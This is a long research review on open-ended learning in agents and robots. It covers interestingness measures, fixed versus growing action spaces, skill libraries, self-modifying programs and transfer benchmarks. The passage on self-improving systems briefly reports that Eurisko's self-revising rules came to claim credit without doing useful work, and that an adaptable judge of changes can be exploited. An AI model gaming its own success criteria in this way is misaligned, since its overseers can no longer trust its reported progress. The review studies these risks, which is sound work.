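The experiment used images, so it does not show that an agent would learn useful skills this way. Learning progress also does not depend on whether the thing learned is useful, so a robot could get as much reward for learning what time the neighbour's lights go off as for learning to pour. A person also has to choose the target for the initial error, which determines how strange something can be before the system stops trying to learn it.

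### Letting a language model judge what is interesting

People can judge whether something is interesting without a stated purpose. On Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory, visitors choose which images to breed. Stanley and colleagues describe a growing archive that has branched into insects, animals and faces. But people are too slow to judge every step of a robot's training.

In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced OMNI (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness), which uses a language model instead. They reasoned that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned much of what people find interesting. It could classify turning a cup by one more degree as technically new but dull, and rinsing the cup as worth learning.

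A model that imitates people's judgement handles the vase and the cups better than a formula does, but it may not protect stepping stones. If a behaviour looks pointless to people, the model will probably discard it, just as a fixed objective would. Its judgement also comes from what people have already written, which is a poor guide to things nobody has thought of.

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes a standard that needs no outside judge. An agent makes progress when it can do more things, and more complicated ones, with a smaller set of reusable building blocks. Under this standard, learning to tilt objects would count for a lot if the robot could then pour, water plants and empty a bin, while arranging cups in another order would count for little. The standard does not measure whether the combinations are useful to the owner.

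### Novelty without accumulation

*TerraLingua*, a study from March 2026, measured novelty and accumulation separately in a simulated society of language-model agents. Each run began with twenty agents on a grid. They had to find food, could reproduce, and lived for at most 100 time steps. They could also leave notes for others to read, copy or change. Runs lasted up to 3,000 steps, with five runs for each set of conditions.

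A separate language model scored each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes. The scores depend heavily on timing. A note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" got a 5 because it came first. The researchers averaged five scores for each note, and measured complexity separately from its vocabulary, grammar and predictability:

| Condition | Highly novel notes | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
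| Standard: scarce food, free notes | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Writing a note costs energy | 0.98% | 0.60 |
| Instructions to be creative | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Agents wrote less complex notes in the two conditions with the most novelty than in the standard condition. The longest chain of notes, each building on an earlier one, averaged 175 notes in the standard condition and 102 with plentiful food. The researchers concluded that the extra novelty came from noisier output, and that agents produced new notes without building systematically on old ones.

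The runs differed in length, which complicates this conclusion. Societies in the standard condition survived for 1,671 steps on average, against 419 with plentiful food, so they had four times as long to build chains. The chains grew faster with plentiful food, by about one note every 4 steps instead of every 10. A long-lived society also has more old notes for a new note to resemble, which lowers its share of novel notes. Length cannot explain everything, since the societies told to be creative died out after 108 steps and still had few highly novel notes.

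Novelty and accumulation did not always trade off against each other. When agents could not read notes, they produced very little novelty and the chains were shallow, so access to earlier work seems to help with both.

TerraLingua studies a population rather than an individual. The agents' underlying model never changes, but their shared collection of notes grows. The closest equivalent in a single robot is its library of skills, where one could likewise ask whether new skills build on old ones or are simply added alongside them.

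### Evidence that would decide the matter

Experiments could settle whether agents that pursue novelty for its own sake become more capable than agents that discard useless behaviour early, but not how people should use the word "open-ended".

A suitable test would let robots explore freely and then give them unfamiliar tasks, a format that Sigaud and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper by Emilio Cartoni and Gianluca Baldassarre. Since every robot faces the same tasks, researchers can compare robots that explored in completely different ways. They could give identical robots the same amount of time and have them pursue novelty, learning progress, what a language model rates as interesting, or their owners' stated purposes. The tasks would have to include some that no owner had mentioned.

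Tests would also have to take place at several points in time, because stepping stones become useful late and a short experiment favours learning with a purpose. Both sides would have predicted that the simulated arm given a user's purpose would improve on related goals and get slightly worse on others, so that result provides little evidence about which approach is better in the long term.

Researchers could also use this experiment to test the definitions by ranking the robots on each definition's measure and seeing which ranking best predicts success on the later tasks. A robot that behaved like the vase would score well for novelty and learnability but fail those tasks.

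Testing whether seemingly useless skills are stepping stones requires a more direct experiment. If the robot records which skills it built each new skill from, researchers could wait until it can water plants, then look for ancestors of that skill that seemed useless when they first appeared. They could delete those ancestors from a copy of the robot saved before it learned to water, and let it learn again. They would also need to delete equally many randomly chosen skills from a second copy, because losing any skills might slow a robot down. If the first copy took much longer than the second to learn to water plants, the seemingly useless skills had mattered.

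## Do fixed state and action spaces limit what an agent can learn?

Every skill in that experiment, useless or not, would consist of the same motor commands, chosen on the basis of the same camera images. Whether this restricts the robot depends on what "fixed" means. A designer may settle three different things in advance:

- The interface, such as camera images and motor commands.
- The abstractions, which are the descriptions and choices that the agent uses to make decisions, such as "the can is full" or "tilt".
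- The task space, or the range of tasks the agent can ever meet.

Systems from earlier sections combine these in different ways:

| System | Interface | Abstractions | Task space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | Fixed | Fixed by hand | A few related tasks |
| AdA | Fixed | Formed inside the network during training | Fixed by the generator |
| OMNI-EPIC | Fixed | Formed inside the network during training | Grows |
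| The robot of the 2018 framework | Fixed | Built for each task | Grows as people bring new tasks |

Doncieux and colleagues argue that a single state and action space cannot serve all tasks efficiently. They are objecting to fixed abstractions, since their own robot has the same raw sensors and motors throughout. Sigaud and colleagues say that other multitask frameworks use the same spaces for every task, by which they mean that the policies share one input and output format. AdA has fixed spaces in this second sense, but its network may still represent a chase and a search for a hidden object quite differently. The remaining disagreement is over whether the abstractions a network forms by itself are good enough.

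### What an agent can express and what it can learn

Fixed state and action spaces limit what an agent can learn to do, but often less than they seem to. If wet and dry soil look identical to a plant-watering robot's camera, and the robot has no other way to tell them apart, it will never learn to water only dry plants. But a robot with a force sensor in its wrist could lift the pot and use its weight to judge whether the soil is wet.

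A small set of actions is not much of a limit either. People write novels and computer programs on the same hundred or so keys, and an agent with 18 buttons can press them in 18ᵏ different sequences of length k, or about 3.6 trillion for ten presses. The logarithmic cap for finite action sets applies to single choices, not long sequences.

The more serious problem is the time it takes to find a useful sequence. Suppose the robot has four actions, and watering the fern requires one particular sequence of ten. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of that length, so a robot that acts at random will find the right one about once in a million attempts. Now suppose it also has two skills, each a fixed sequence of five actions. One fetches the can and the other pours. The robot then has six options for each choice, and the right plan is one of 6 × 6 = 36 plans with two choices.

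If the two skills don't help with the fern, they slow the search. The robot still has six options at each choice, so the sequence it needs is one of 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176, and random attempts find it about 58 times less often than with the four original actions alone. A systematic search is slowed much less, because only 1,060,868 plans made from the six options last exactly ten steps, about 1% more than with the four original actions.

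The robot could have produced the right sequence without the skills, which changed only how long it took to find. A claim that fixed spaces limit an agent may mean either that some behaviour is impossible or that the agent won't discover it in its lifetime. The evidence mostly concerns how long discovery takes.

### Chess from a camera image

Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, argues that a generally intelligent agent needs rich senses and fine motor control to handle many kinds of problem, but can solve many of them only with a description made for each one.

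Konidaris gives the example of chess. AlphaZero learned to play extraordinarily well in about four hours by playing only against itself. But people had already defined its world as an 8-by-8 board, on which each square was empty or held one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, and had limited its actions to legal moves. A robot learning chess would start with high-resolution video and the motors in its joints. It would have to recognise the same position on a wooden board and a plastic one, from any angle and in any light. He thinks the only computationally feasible way for it to learn is to build a representation much like AlphaZero's. Nobody could supply all such representations beforehand, because the robot might also have to juggle or schedule a flight.

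Konidaris models the agent as having one large MDP, built from its raw senses and motor commands, in which only the reward (and possibly the discount factor) changes from task to task. The agent then derives a smaller MDP for each task.

Deep networks can do well without a separate step for forming abstractions. One network design, with one learning algorithm, learned to play many Atari video games from raw pixels. Konidaris argues that the network still forms abstractions. It passes the image through many layers and chooses a move based only on the last one, so training pushes it to turn the image into a compact description that is useful for choosing moves.

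This answer saves his argument, but it also means an agent can have abstractions without the explicit MDPs that Doncieux and colleagues want. It works better for descriptions of the situation than for actions, because the Atari player still picks from the same joystick moves at every step.

Abstract actions are harder to get right. Researchers have proposed many rules for choosing them, such as learning to reach doorways because many routes pass through them. Konidaris notes that poorly chosen skills can slow learning, as in the fern example. Choosing the best skills is NP-hard even in a very simple version of the problem, so no known method solves every case efficiently. If the skills are meant for future tasks, the agent also has to predict from limited experience which ones will be useful.

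The order in which an agent builds its abstractions also matters. An agent that starts with states may invent some that no skill can reliably reach. Konidaris's group started with skills instead. Their robot had a skill for opening a cupboard and used its sensor data to work out what the skill depended on. It formed symbols for standing in front of the cupboard, having its arms folded away, and the cupboard being closed or open. Every symbol was useful for planning because the robot had built it around something it could do. However, the method is limited by the skills the robot starts with.

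### When the set of actions changes

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, studied agents that receive new actions from time to time during learning, as a shop's recommendation system does when new products arrive. An ordinary policy has parameters for each action, so it cannot use an action that did not exist when it was trained.

Chandak and colleagues split the policy into two parts. The first maps the current state to a point in a learned space, where actions with similar effects lie close together. The second maps that point to one of the available actions. The agent learns this space without reward, by predicting which action led from one state to the next. When new actions become available, only the second part needs new parameters. The agent first learns where the new actions belong in the space, then improves its policy.

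They also proved a limit on how much an agent loses by having only some of the possible actions:

loss ≤ γρεR / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the largest possible reward for one step, ε measures how far apart neighbouring available actions are, and ρ measures how quickly the effects of actions change with that distance. If γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 90ρεR. The total discounted reward always lies between −10R and 10R, so the loss can never exceed 20R, and the 90ρεR limit is informative only if ρε is below about 0.22.

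The theorem also implies that if new actions keep arriving from all over the space, the gaps between them close and the best achievable performance stops rising. New actions in this model only fill in a space of fixed extent, so in Taylor's terms the growth is exploratory, even though the list of actions gets longer forever.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method in a maze with 256 possible movements and on two recommendation problems, one with 1,498 video tutorials and the other with 1,843 tools in editing software. They randomly divided each set of actions into five parts and released them one at a time. The better version of their method performed almost twice as well as relearning from scratch or adding parameters for the new actions. It was already ahead before the first new actions arrived, so part of the gain came from the learned space rather than from adapting to change. The random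 division also ensured that new actions resembled old ones. Chandak and colleagues do not expect the method to work well when new actions are unrelated to earlier ones, which is the case that matters most for open-ended learning.

Later methods need less retraining. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a policy that can use actions absent from its training after observing what they do. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, trained a model that could handle action sets of a new size, order and meaning without retraining. They tested it on bandits and a simple grid world, where it sometimes beat models trained for one particular action set.

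Actions can also disappear, for instance when a robot loses a finger. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, trained agents on three versions of a game in turn, with more actions each time or fewer. Like Chandak and colleagues, they separated the policy from the list of actions. They compared their agent with one that always had every action, and with one that simply continued training:

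| Game and change | Always had every action | Pan and colleagues' method | Simply continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, more actions | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| MiniGrid, fewer actions | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Bigfish, fewer actions | 24.77 | 10.03 | 3.01 |
| Atlantis, fewer actions | 296,949 | 32,818 | 2,913 |

In the simple grid world, adapting to new actions was easy, even for the agent that just kept training. Adapting to the loss of actions was much harder, and in the two more complex games the new method scored only 40% and 11% as much as the agent that had every action. The agent's view of the world and the effect of each action stayed the same in all these experiments.

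### Robots with different bodies

A new robot body changes the agent's interface, for example by adding a joint to the arm or moving the camera. Current robot models, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. Developers train them on data from many robots and often describe every movement by the position of the hand, so that the same description works for arms with different joints.

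Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) found in *LAP* that, despite this shared action space, existing models rarely worked on a new robot without further training, even if only the gripper or the position of the wrist camera had changed. They trained the main network to describe movements in words, such as "move forward 5 cm". It had already learned to produce this kind of output from ordinary text, so the training does less damage to what it has learned about objects and scenes. A second, smaller network uses the main network's internal features to produce the actual movements.

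The model was tested on three robot arms that were not in its training data, with two tasks for each arm and 20 trials of each task. It succeeded in more than half of the trials on average, while the publicly available models tested never succeeded. Other comparison models had the same network design and training data as the new model, and differed only in how the main network learned to represent actions. The best of these succeeded about half as often as the new model.

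That comparison is good evidence that abstractions matter when the interface is the same. Every model received images and produced hand movements, but the description used in training made a difference of about 30 percentage points. This supports Konidaris and Doncieux on the value of a good description. However, people chose the description and used the same one for every task. All the robots had a single arm, and harder jobs such as hanging up a roll of tape still required demonstrations on the new robot.

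*Cloak* (2026) instead attributes most of the problem to appearance, since a model sees an unfamiliar gripper in its camera images, so it masks the gripper. *KITE* (2026) addresses differences in how robots move. One part of the system predicts where and how to touch an object, and another turns this into commands for a particular robot. Only the second part has to learn for a new robot, and it learns from a model of the robot's joints, without demonstrations. These explanations are compatible, since a new robot both looks and moves differently, but a fair comparison would require testing all three methods on the same robots.

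Companies also report quick adaptation. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could transfer motions learned on one robot to another without specialising the model to each body. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that a smaller model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape, sensors and joints are very different. Parada's announcement gives no success rates for these robots.

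The household robot could therefore get a second arm and keep much of what it knows. Engineers would still have to fit the arm and collect the examples, so none of this shows an agent extending its own interface.

### Agents that write their own actions

An agent can extend its abstractions by writing programs. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, was an influential early example. A language model played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs that called a fixed set of game commands. When a program worked, Voyager stored it in a skill library with a description, so it could find it later and call it from new programs. For example, a program for making an iron pickaxe could call an earlier one for smelting iron. The language model also proposed the next task. Voyager collected more kinds of item than earlier language-model agents, and it could use its library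 in a newly generated world.

Voyager's interface stayed fixed while its skill library and list of tasks grew. A general programming language can already express any computable way of choosing among the game commands, so the library made no new behaviour possible. It shortened the programs Voyager had to find, as with the two five-step skills for the fern.

DreamCoder, an older system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, solves a set of programming tasks, looks for fragments that recur in the solutions, and adds them to its library as new functions for later tasks. Requiring fragments to recur should keep out many of the useless skills that slow a search.

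Some agents edit the program that runs them. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, a program may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change is useful. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, point out that the program can change its standard of success only if the new standard is provably better according to the old one. Newer systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025, rely on evidence that a change works instead of proof. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine of June 2026, the program that judges the changes evolves along with the agent.

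An agent that uses a fixed test to decide which changes to keep will discard any change whose value the test cannot detect. But a test that can change can be exploited. In Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, rules of thumb could revise other rules of thumb, including those that decided what was worth pursuing. Some rules came to receive credit without doing anything useful.

Lenat's earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, shows how much the starting language matters. It searched for interesting mathematical concepts by changing small Lisp programs, and it seemed remarkably creative. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that much of this apparent creativity came from Lisp itself, because random changes to short Lisp programs often produced meaningful mathematics. Some of the creativity therefore belonged to the people who chose the representation.

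### Composing and inventing

In *Beyond Fixed Representations* (July 2026), Yuan Cao and Haiqian Yang argue that current systems are good at recombining inherited concepts but rarely decide for themselves that they need a new one. They call this the vocabulary gap. Concepts such as number, entropy and gene let people state and solve problems they could not describe before. Cao and Yang also describe a verifier gap, which is the difficulty of judging a new concept when its value will only appear later.

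They propose a test for whether a new concept is useful. Take a family of tasks and a limited budget for searching, and let the length of a task's solution be infinite if the agent cannot find one within the budget. A new concept passes if it meets two conditions:

- The length of its definition plus the total length of the solutions that use it is less than the total length of the solutions without it.
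- It brings some tasks within the budget that were previously out of reach.

Suppose the robot has ten chores that involve pouring, each with a 60-line program. Defining "pour" takes 25 lines and shortens each program to 40 lines, so the total falls from 600 lines to 25 + 400 = 425. With only one chore, the definition would raise the total from 60 lines to 25 + 40 = 65.

Taken literally, though, the two conditions do not work together. If some task had no solution within the budget before, the old total is infinite. The new concept then meets the first condition however long its definition is, as long as every task now has a solution. If even one task still has no solution, the new total is infinite too, and the concept fails the first condition however useful it is for the other tasks. The obvious fix is to compare lengths only for tasks that the agent can solve both with and without the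 concept.

Even after this repair, the test does not separate inventing from composing. The two five-step skills pass if the family contains enough chores that use them. With these skills, the robot could find a plan within a budget of a hundred attempts that previously took a million random ones, yet the skills are just sequences of its four original actions. Cao and Yang accept that DreamCoder already does a limited version of what they want, within formal programming languages and with tasks and a judge supplied by people. If so, composing and inventing differ largely in breadth and autonomy.

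A new instrument can give an agent information that its existing sensors do not capture. If moisture does not affect a camera's images, for example, no combination of those images will produce a moisture reading. Many scientific advances depended on instruments that made new things measurable. An agent that could design and fit its own sensors would extend both what it can express and what it can find. Current agents could do this to a limited extent by asking their owners to buy a sensor.

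Cao and Yang rank systems from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, a system produces answers directly. At level 1, it improves them by repeatedly testing them against a fixed standard. DreamCoder and automated research systems are at level 2, because they extend their own library or range of hypotheses within a framework that people supplied. A level 3 system would invent concepts, keep them, and revise its own standards of success. Cao and Yang judged in July 2026 that no general system had clearly reached level 3. They describe their own framework as mainly conceptual and in need of controlled experiments.

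Hegelich and colleagues make the stronger claim that no architecture with a fixed state description, a fixed mechanism for changing state and a fixed starting point can produce histories that contain irreducible information. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The standard argument for such limits is that if a program runs without input or chance, anyone who has it can recreate its state after t steps by running it for t steps. The state therefore contains hardly more information than the program and the number t, which takes about 20 bits to write down for a million steps and 30 for a billion.

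We can infer little from this limit about what an agent can learn to do. A robot is not a closed program, because its camera constantly brings in new information. A closed program can also become very capable. For example, a chess program can become very strong by training against itself from a fixed random seed, even though it adds almost no information in this sense. Hegelich and colleagues consider all physical systems fixed in the relevant way, so the limit would apply to people too and cannot explain why a person could be open-ended and a robot could not.

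### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers could test the claim about efficiency by giving a long series of chores to three robots with the same body, sensors, motors and hours of practice. One would keep a growing library of abstractions, one would use a single network to turn camera images into motor commands, and one would use a good set of abstractions that people fixed at the start. The important result would be how much practice each robot needs for its hundredth chore compared with its tenth.

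If the single network's practice time fell as fast as the growing-library robot's, explicit redescription would be unnecessary, at least for household chores. If the network's practice time stayed high, Doncieux and colleagues would be right about efficiency. The robot with fixed abstractions should do well at first, then encounter a chore that its abstractions cannot describe.

A further comparison would show whether the library helps because of its abstractions or because of the experience used to learn them. Researchers could take a robot with a library of a hundred skills and give a copy the same recorded experience but no library. Both robots could produce the same behaviours, so any difference in later learning would come from how easily each one finds them.

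The vocabulary gap needs a different test. Cao and Yang ask whether a model that had never encountered the idea of number could form it after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people. Removing every trace of number from a language model's training text would be very difficult, but a robot could learn in a simulator without seeing any number words. It could practise bringing one cup per guest for up to three guests. If it could then do the same for seven guests, and also knock on a door as many times as there were plates on a table, it would have something close to a reusable concept of number.

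The researchers would still have supplied the tasks that reward counting. To test the verifier gap as well, they would have to check whether the robot forms and keeps the concept before any task requires it.

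## Do these agents carry knowledge to new tasks?

A robot that learned about number by fetching cups and then knocked on a door the right number of times would have carried knowledge to a very different task. Most published tests make smaller changes. There are four kinds of change, and each affects a different part of the MDP:

1. A new instance of a known task. The household robot vacuums a flat it has never entered, so only its starting situation differs.
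2. A new goal. The robot knows the flat, but the owner asks it for the first time to pair up the shoes, so the reward differs.
3. New rules. The owner replaces a gas hob with an induction hob, which heats only magnetic pans. Familiar actions now have unfamiliar effects, so the transitions differ.
4. A new state or action space. Engineers fit a soil-moisture probe or a second arm.

Changes further down the list are usually harder to cope with, but not always. For example, a vacuuming robot that could easily learn to put shoes in the toy box might fail in a flat full of mirrors.

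A task can also be new to the agent but familiar to its designers. A good result is stronger evidence of open-ended learning if the designers knew little about the test while building the agent.

The results in earlier sections fall mostly in the middle of the list. XLand tested new goals and used other trained agents as the baseline, while AdA tested new rules and compared its agents with people. DREAM's striking task was a new goal, and Kinetix changed the scene and the agent's body but never the goal. In every case, the same team designed both the training and the test.

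### Free play first, goals later

Cartoni and Baldassarre (2018), in *Autonomous discovery of the goal space to learn a parameterized skill*, let a simulated agent explore without any goals, then tested it on goals it had not been given before. They drew these goals at random from everything the agent's movements could bring about and scored the agent by the share it reached.

During free play, the agent has to discover which outcomes it can produce. A 50-by-50-pixel colour image consists of 7,500 numbers, and nearly every combination of them looks like static, so an agent that chose its practice goals at random from all possible images would spend nearly all its time trying to produce static.

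Cartoni and Baldassarre's method stores every movement it tries, together with the image that resulted. It scores each stored image as novelty search does, by its average distance from its nearest neighbours, and picks the highest-scoring one, because undiscovered outcomes probably lie nearby. It then slightly alters the movement that produced this image, tries the new movement and stores the result, without ever picking a goal from the space of images. When someone later shows it a goal image, it repeats the stored movement whose image is most similar.

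The baseline was skill babbling, an earlier method that invents goals by adding noise to outcomes it has already reached. The tasks were moving a three-jointed arm, pushing a disc around a square, and changing an object's colour by touching it in different places. Both methods learned when given descriptions tailored to the task, such as the disc's coordinates. From camera images, only the new method did consistently well. Skill babbling mostly stayed close to its starting point, because adding noise to an image rarely produces an image of a possible scene.

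Cartoni and Baldassarre's results are good evidence that an agent can find its own goals in raw images, but weaker evidence of transfer, since an agent that repeats the closest stored movement is only looking up what it has already done. The researchers also chose the form of the movements, and the disc returned to the same spot before each trial.

An agent with several skills to learn must choose which to practise. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) favours rewarding growth in competence rather than prediction errors, because an agent's predictions can improve before its skill does. For example, our robot might soon learn to predict that it will miss the pot when it pours. If it were rewarded for prediction errors, it would then get little reward for practising pouring, even though it was still bad at it.

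### The REAL competitions

The European project GOAL-Robots turned this kind of test into a competition, REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning). *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) describes its two phases. In the intrinsic phase, a simulated robot arm plays with objects on a table without rewards, tasks or guidance. In the extrinsic phase, it has to solve tasks it did not know about while playing. Each task is a picture of the objects in some arrangement, which the arm must reproduce within a strict time limit.

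The organisers tried to stop competitors from building their own knowledge of the tasks into the robot. The rules on the competition's web page, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019*, forbade competitors to train the robot on the scoring rule or any variant of it. During the 2020 edition, the organisers answered competitors' questions about less obvious cases on AIcrowd. Competitors could not reward the robot for moving its gripper towards the cube, because that would reveal that the cube mattered, and they could not use image-processing software to find the red cube. They could use a network that compresses images, since it would work equally well for other objects and tasks.

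The 2019 competition showed how hard this is. In *Round 1 Completed*, the organisers reported that the best score so far was 0.235, from controllers that kept the arm still. An arm that moved at random scored about 0.100, because it pushed objects away from places where they were already fairly close to the target. AIcrowd breaks down a total of 0.235 by type of goal: 0.352 for objects on the table, 0.330 for goals that also used a shelf, and 0.021 for goals with no restrictions on position or orientation. The top score on the leaderboard was 0.242, which is 0.007 above a motionless arm, and the next three entries scored exactly 0.235.

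The organisers made the first round of the 2020 competition easier by letting competitors use the objects' positions and a ready-made pushing movement, according to *Welcome to REAL Robots 2020!* The arm then had 15 million time steps of free play before it received 50 goal images. Only two entrants made valid submissions in that round. The second round removed the ready-made push and the object positions. The organisers scheduled a third edition with the same two phases for August 2021 to June 2022, according to ICDL's conference page *REAL Competition*.

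The organisers' own systems did better than random. In *REAL-X*, Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020) built an arm that stores each action with the situation before and after it, then searches for a chain of stored actions that leads to the goal. Because two situations are almost never identical, the search first matches only those that are nearly so, and loosens this standard step by step if it finds no chain.

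The score for each object is e^(−cd), where d is the distance in metres between the object's final position and its target. The constant c is about 13.9, so an object at its target scores 1, an object 5 centimetres away scores 0.5 and one 10 centimetres away scores 0.25. With one object on the table, the average scores were:

| What the robot saw and controlled | Random actions | Best REAL-X version |
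|---|---|---|
| Object's position, ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.216 |
| Camera images, ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.234 |
| Camera images, joint angles | 0.038 | 0.149 |

The ready-made push could not reach the shelf, so it was suitable for only 25 of the 50 goals. If the other 25 contributed almost nothing, the suitable goals averaged about 0.47, the score for an object that ends up five or six centimetres from its target. That is real control over the object, but the baseline was an arm that acted at random, and in 2019 a motionless arm scored more than twice as high as a random one. Some of the improvement over random could therefore come from not knocking the object away.

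More play did not help much. The free phase lasted 15,000 actions, or nearly 21 simulated hours, but only about one action in six moved the object by more than a centimetre. Cartoni and colleagues added a network that predicted which actions would change something, and the arm then moved the object about half the time. With camera images and the push, this raised the score only from 0.222 to 0.234. Most of the performance came from the first 2,000 actions. The arm needed different kinds of action, such as lifting the object onto the shelf. With two objects, the score fell to 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions.

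The competition tests transfer only to new goals, because the table, objects and physics are the same in both phases. Every goal is an arrangement of objects, so an arm that learned to spin the tomato can would get no credit for it. Because there is only one period of free play, the score does not show whether earlier learning makes later learning faster, or whether the arm keeps old skills as it learns new ones. Organisers could test some of this by replacing the can with a ball between the phases, which would change how objects respond to a push, or by alternating several periods of play and testing.

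### Unfamiliar games

Video games make it easier to change the rules. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent built around the Gemini language model. It takes the screen image of a 3D game and written or spoken instructions as input, and acts through a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 could follow instructions in games outside its training and in worlds newly generated by another model, Genie 3. The agent uses the same kind of controls throughout, and many games share conventions such as gathering wood to build things, so a new game may have few new rules. Gemini was also trained on text about games, which makes it hard to tell what SIMA 2 learned from playing.

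ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of abstract, turn-based games that avoid language and outside knowledge as far as possible. The games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. People can solve every game, whereas frontier AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the foundation's semi-private games. Both companies have since released stronger models.

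Agents built for the benchmark soon did far better on its public games. In July 2026, Tycho scored 100% on them at a cost of $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho uses a general model that keeps one long conversation for each game. It can call a second component to write the game's rules as a program, test that program for errors and use it for planning. Another entry, Retrodict, checks its hypotheses about the rules against the recorded history of the game before using any moves to test them.

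The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because Tycho played the public demonstration games, which its developers could study, while the scores below 1% came from models with no special preparation playing semi-private games. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its main leaderboard so that scores reflect the system's intelligence rather than its designers'. Tycho's result still shows that a general model with suitable tools can work out unfamiliar rules. But the benchmark measures how well an agent adapts within a game, so an agent can score 100% without carrying anything from one game to the next.

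### Robots that predict video

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., February 2026) tested physical robots on new kinds of movement. Its model, DreamZero, began as a video generator trained on footage from the web. Given camera images and an instruction, DreamZero predicts the next 1.6 seconds of video and the motor commands that would produce it. Once the robot has moved, real images replace the predicted ones, so errors in the predicted video do not build up.

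DreamZero learned to control a two-armed robot from about 500 hours of recordings of people operating the robot remotely in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and offices. Ye and colleagues defined a task as a combination of a movement and a type of object, so folding a shirt of a different colour and size counts as a known task, while folding socks is a new one. They chose ten tasks absent from the recordings, such as ironing, painting and untying shoelaces, and ran each eight times. Rooms and objects were new in every test, even for known tasks.

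The baselines were two leading robot models, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, which started from models of images and text instead of video. Ye and colleagues trained them on the same recordings. One version of each had already learned from thousands of hours of data from other robots, and one had not. The scores are average progress through a task, so partial success counts:

| Model | Known tasks | Ten new tasks |
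|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Baselines pretrained on other robots | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| Baselines without that pretraining | near 0% | under 1% |

The pretrained baselines' earlier data may have included some of the ten tasks, which would give them an advantage. However, DreamZero scored 2.3 times as much as these baselines on the known tasks and 2.4 times as much on the new ones. It is clearly the better robot controller, but these figures do not suggest that its performance drops much less than theirs when the task is new.

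Partial credit can also make a model look more capable than it is. The pretrained baselines often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which can count as progress. On a second robot, which had one arm, Ye and colleagues also counted complete successes on 20 new tasks, with two attempts at each. DreamZero averaged 49% progress but completed only 9 of 40 attempts, while GR00T N1.6 completed 5 and π0.5 completed 3.

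Most of DreamZero's failures came from its video prediction, and the robot carried out whatever the video showed. If the video shows shoelaces being untied correctly, the robot has a reasonable chance of untying them. This suggests that much of the knowledge that transfers is about how events look and was learned from web video. On simple pick-and-place tasks, a version with 14 billion parameters reached 50% progress, compared with 21% for one with 5 billion, partly because the smaller version predicted things that could not happen.

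Ye and colleagues also showed DreamZero short videos of nine of the new tasks, without motor commands. Twenty minutes of footage from another robot raised its progress on these tasks from 38.3% to 55.4%, and twelve minutes of people doing them raised it to 54.3%. The standard errors were between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so these gains of 16 or 17 points could be due to chance. Because DreamZero had seen videos of the tasks, this tested quick learning rather than success on unseen tasks.

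DreamZero's move to a different robot is the only result here with new state and action spaces. After training on 30 minutes of recorded play from another two-armed robot, it still followed instructions and handled objects that were not in that data, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The evidence consists of demonstrations without scores, and both robots have similar grippers.

### Agents that share what they learn

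DreamZero carries knowledge to new tasks, but it learns from recordings that people made and doesn't choose what to learn. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that choose their own goals in Minecraft. Three language-model agents play in separate copies of a world. Each sets itself a goal every morning and acts by writing short programs.

At the end of each game day, each agent sorts what it learned into private memories, such as where it built a camp, and general knowledge, which is available to the other agents as programs or written advice. The system copies programs unchanged, but every two days it merges the advice from all three agents, combining duplicates and trying to resolve contradictions.

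Yuan and colleagues compared groups that had the whole system with agents that shared nothing and with agents that kept no memory at all. Each version ran ten times for 30 game days, with three agents per run. Obsidian is a hard material that takes many steps to obtain:

| Version | Deaths per agent | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
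| No sharing | 17.4 | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| No memory, reflection or skills | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

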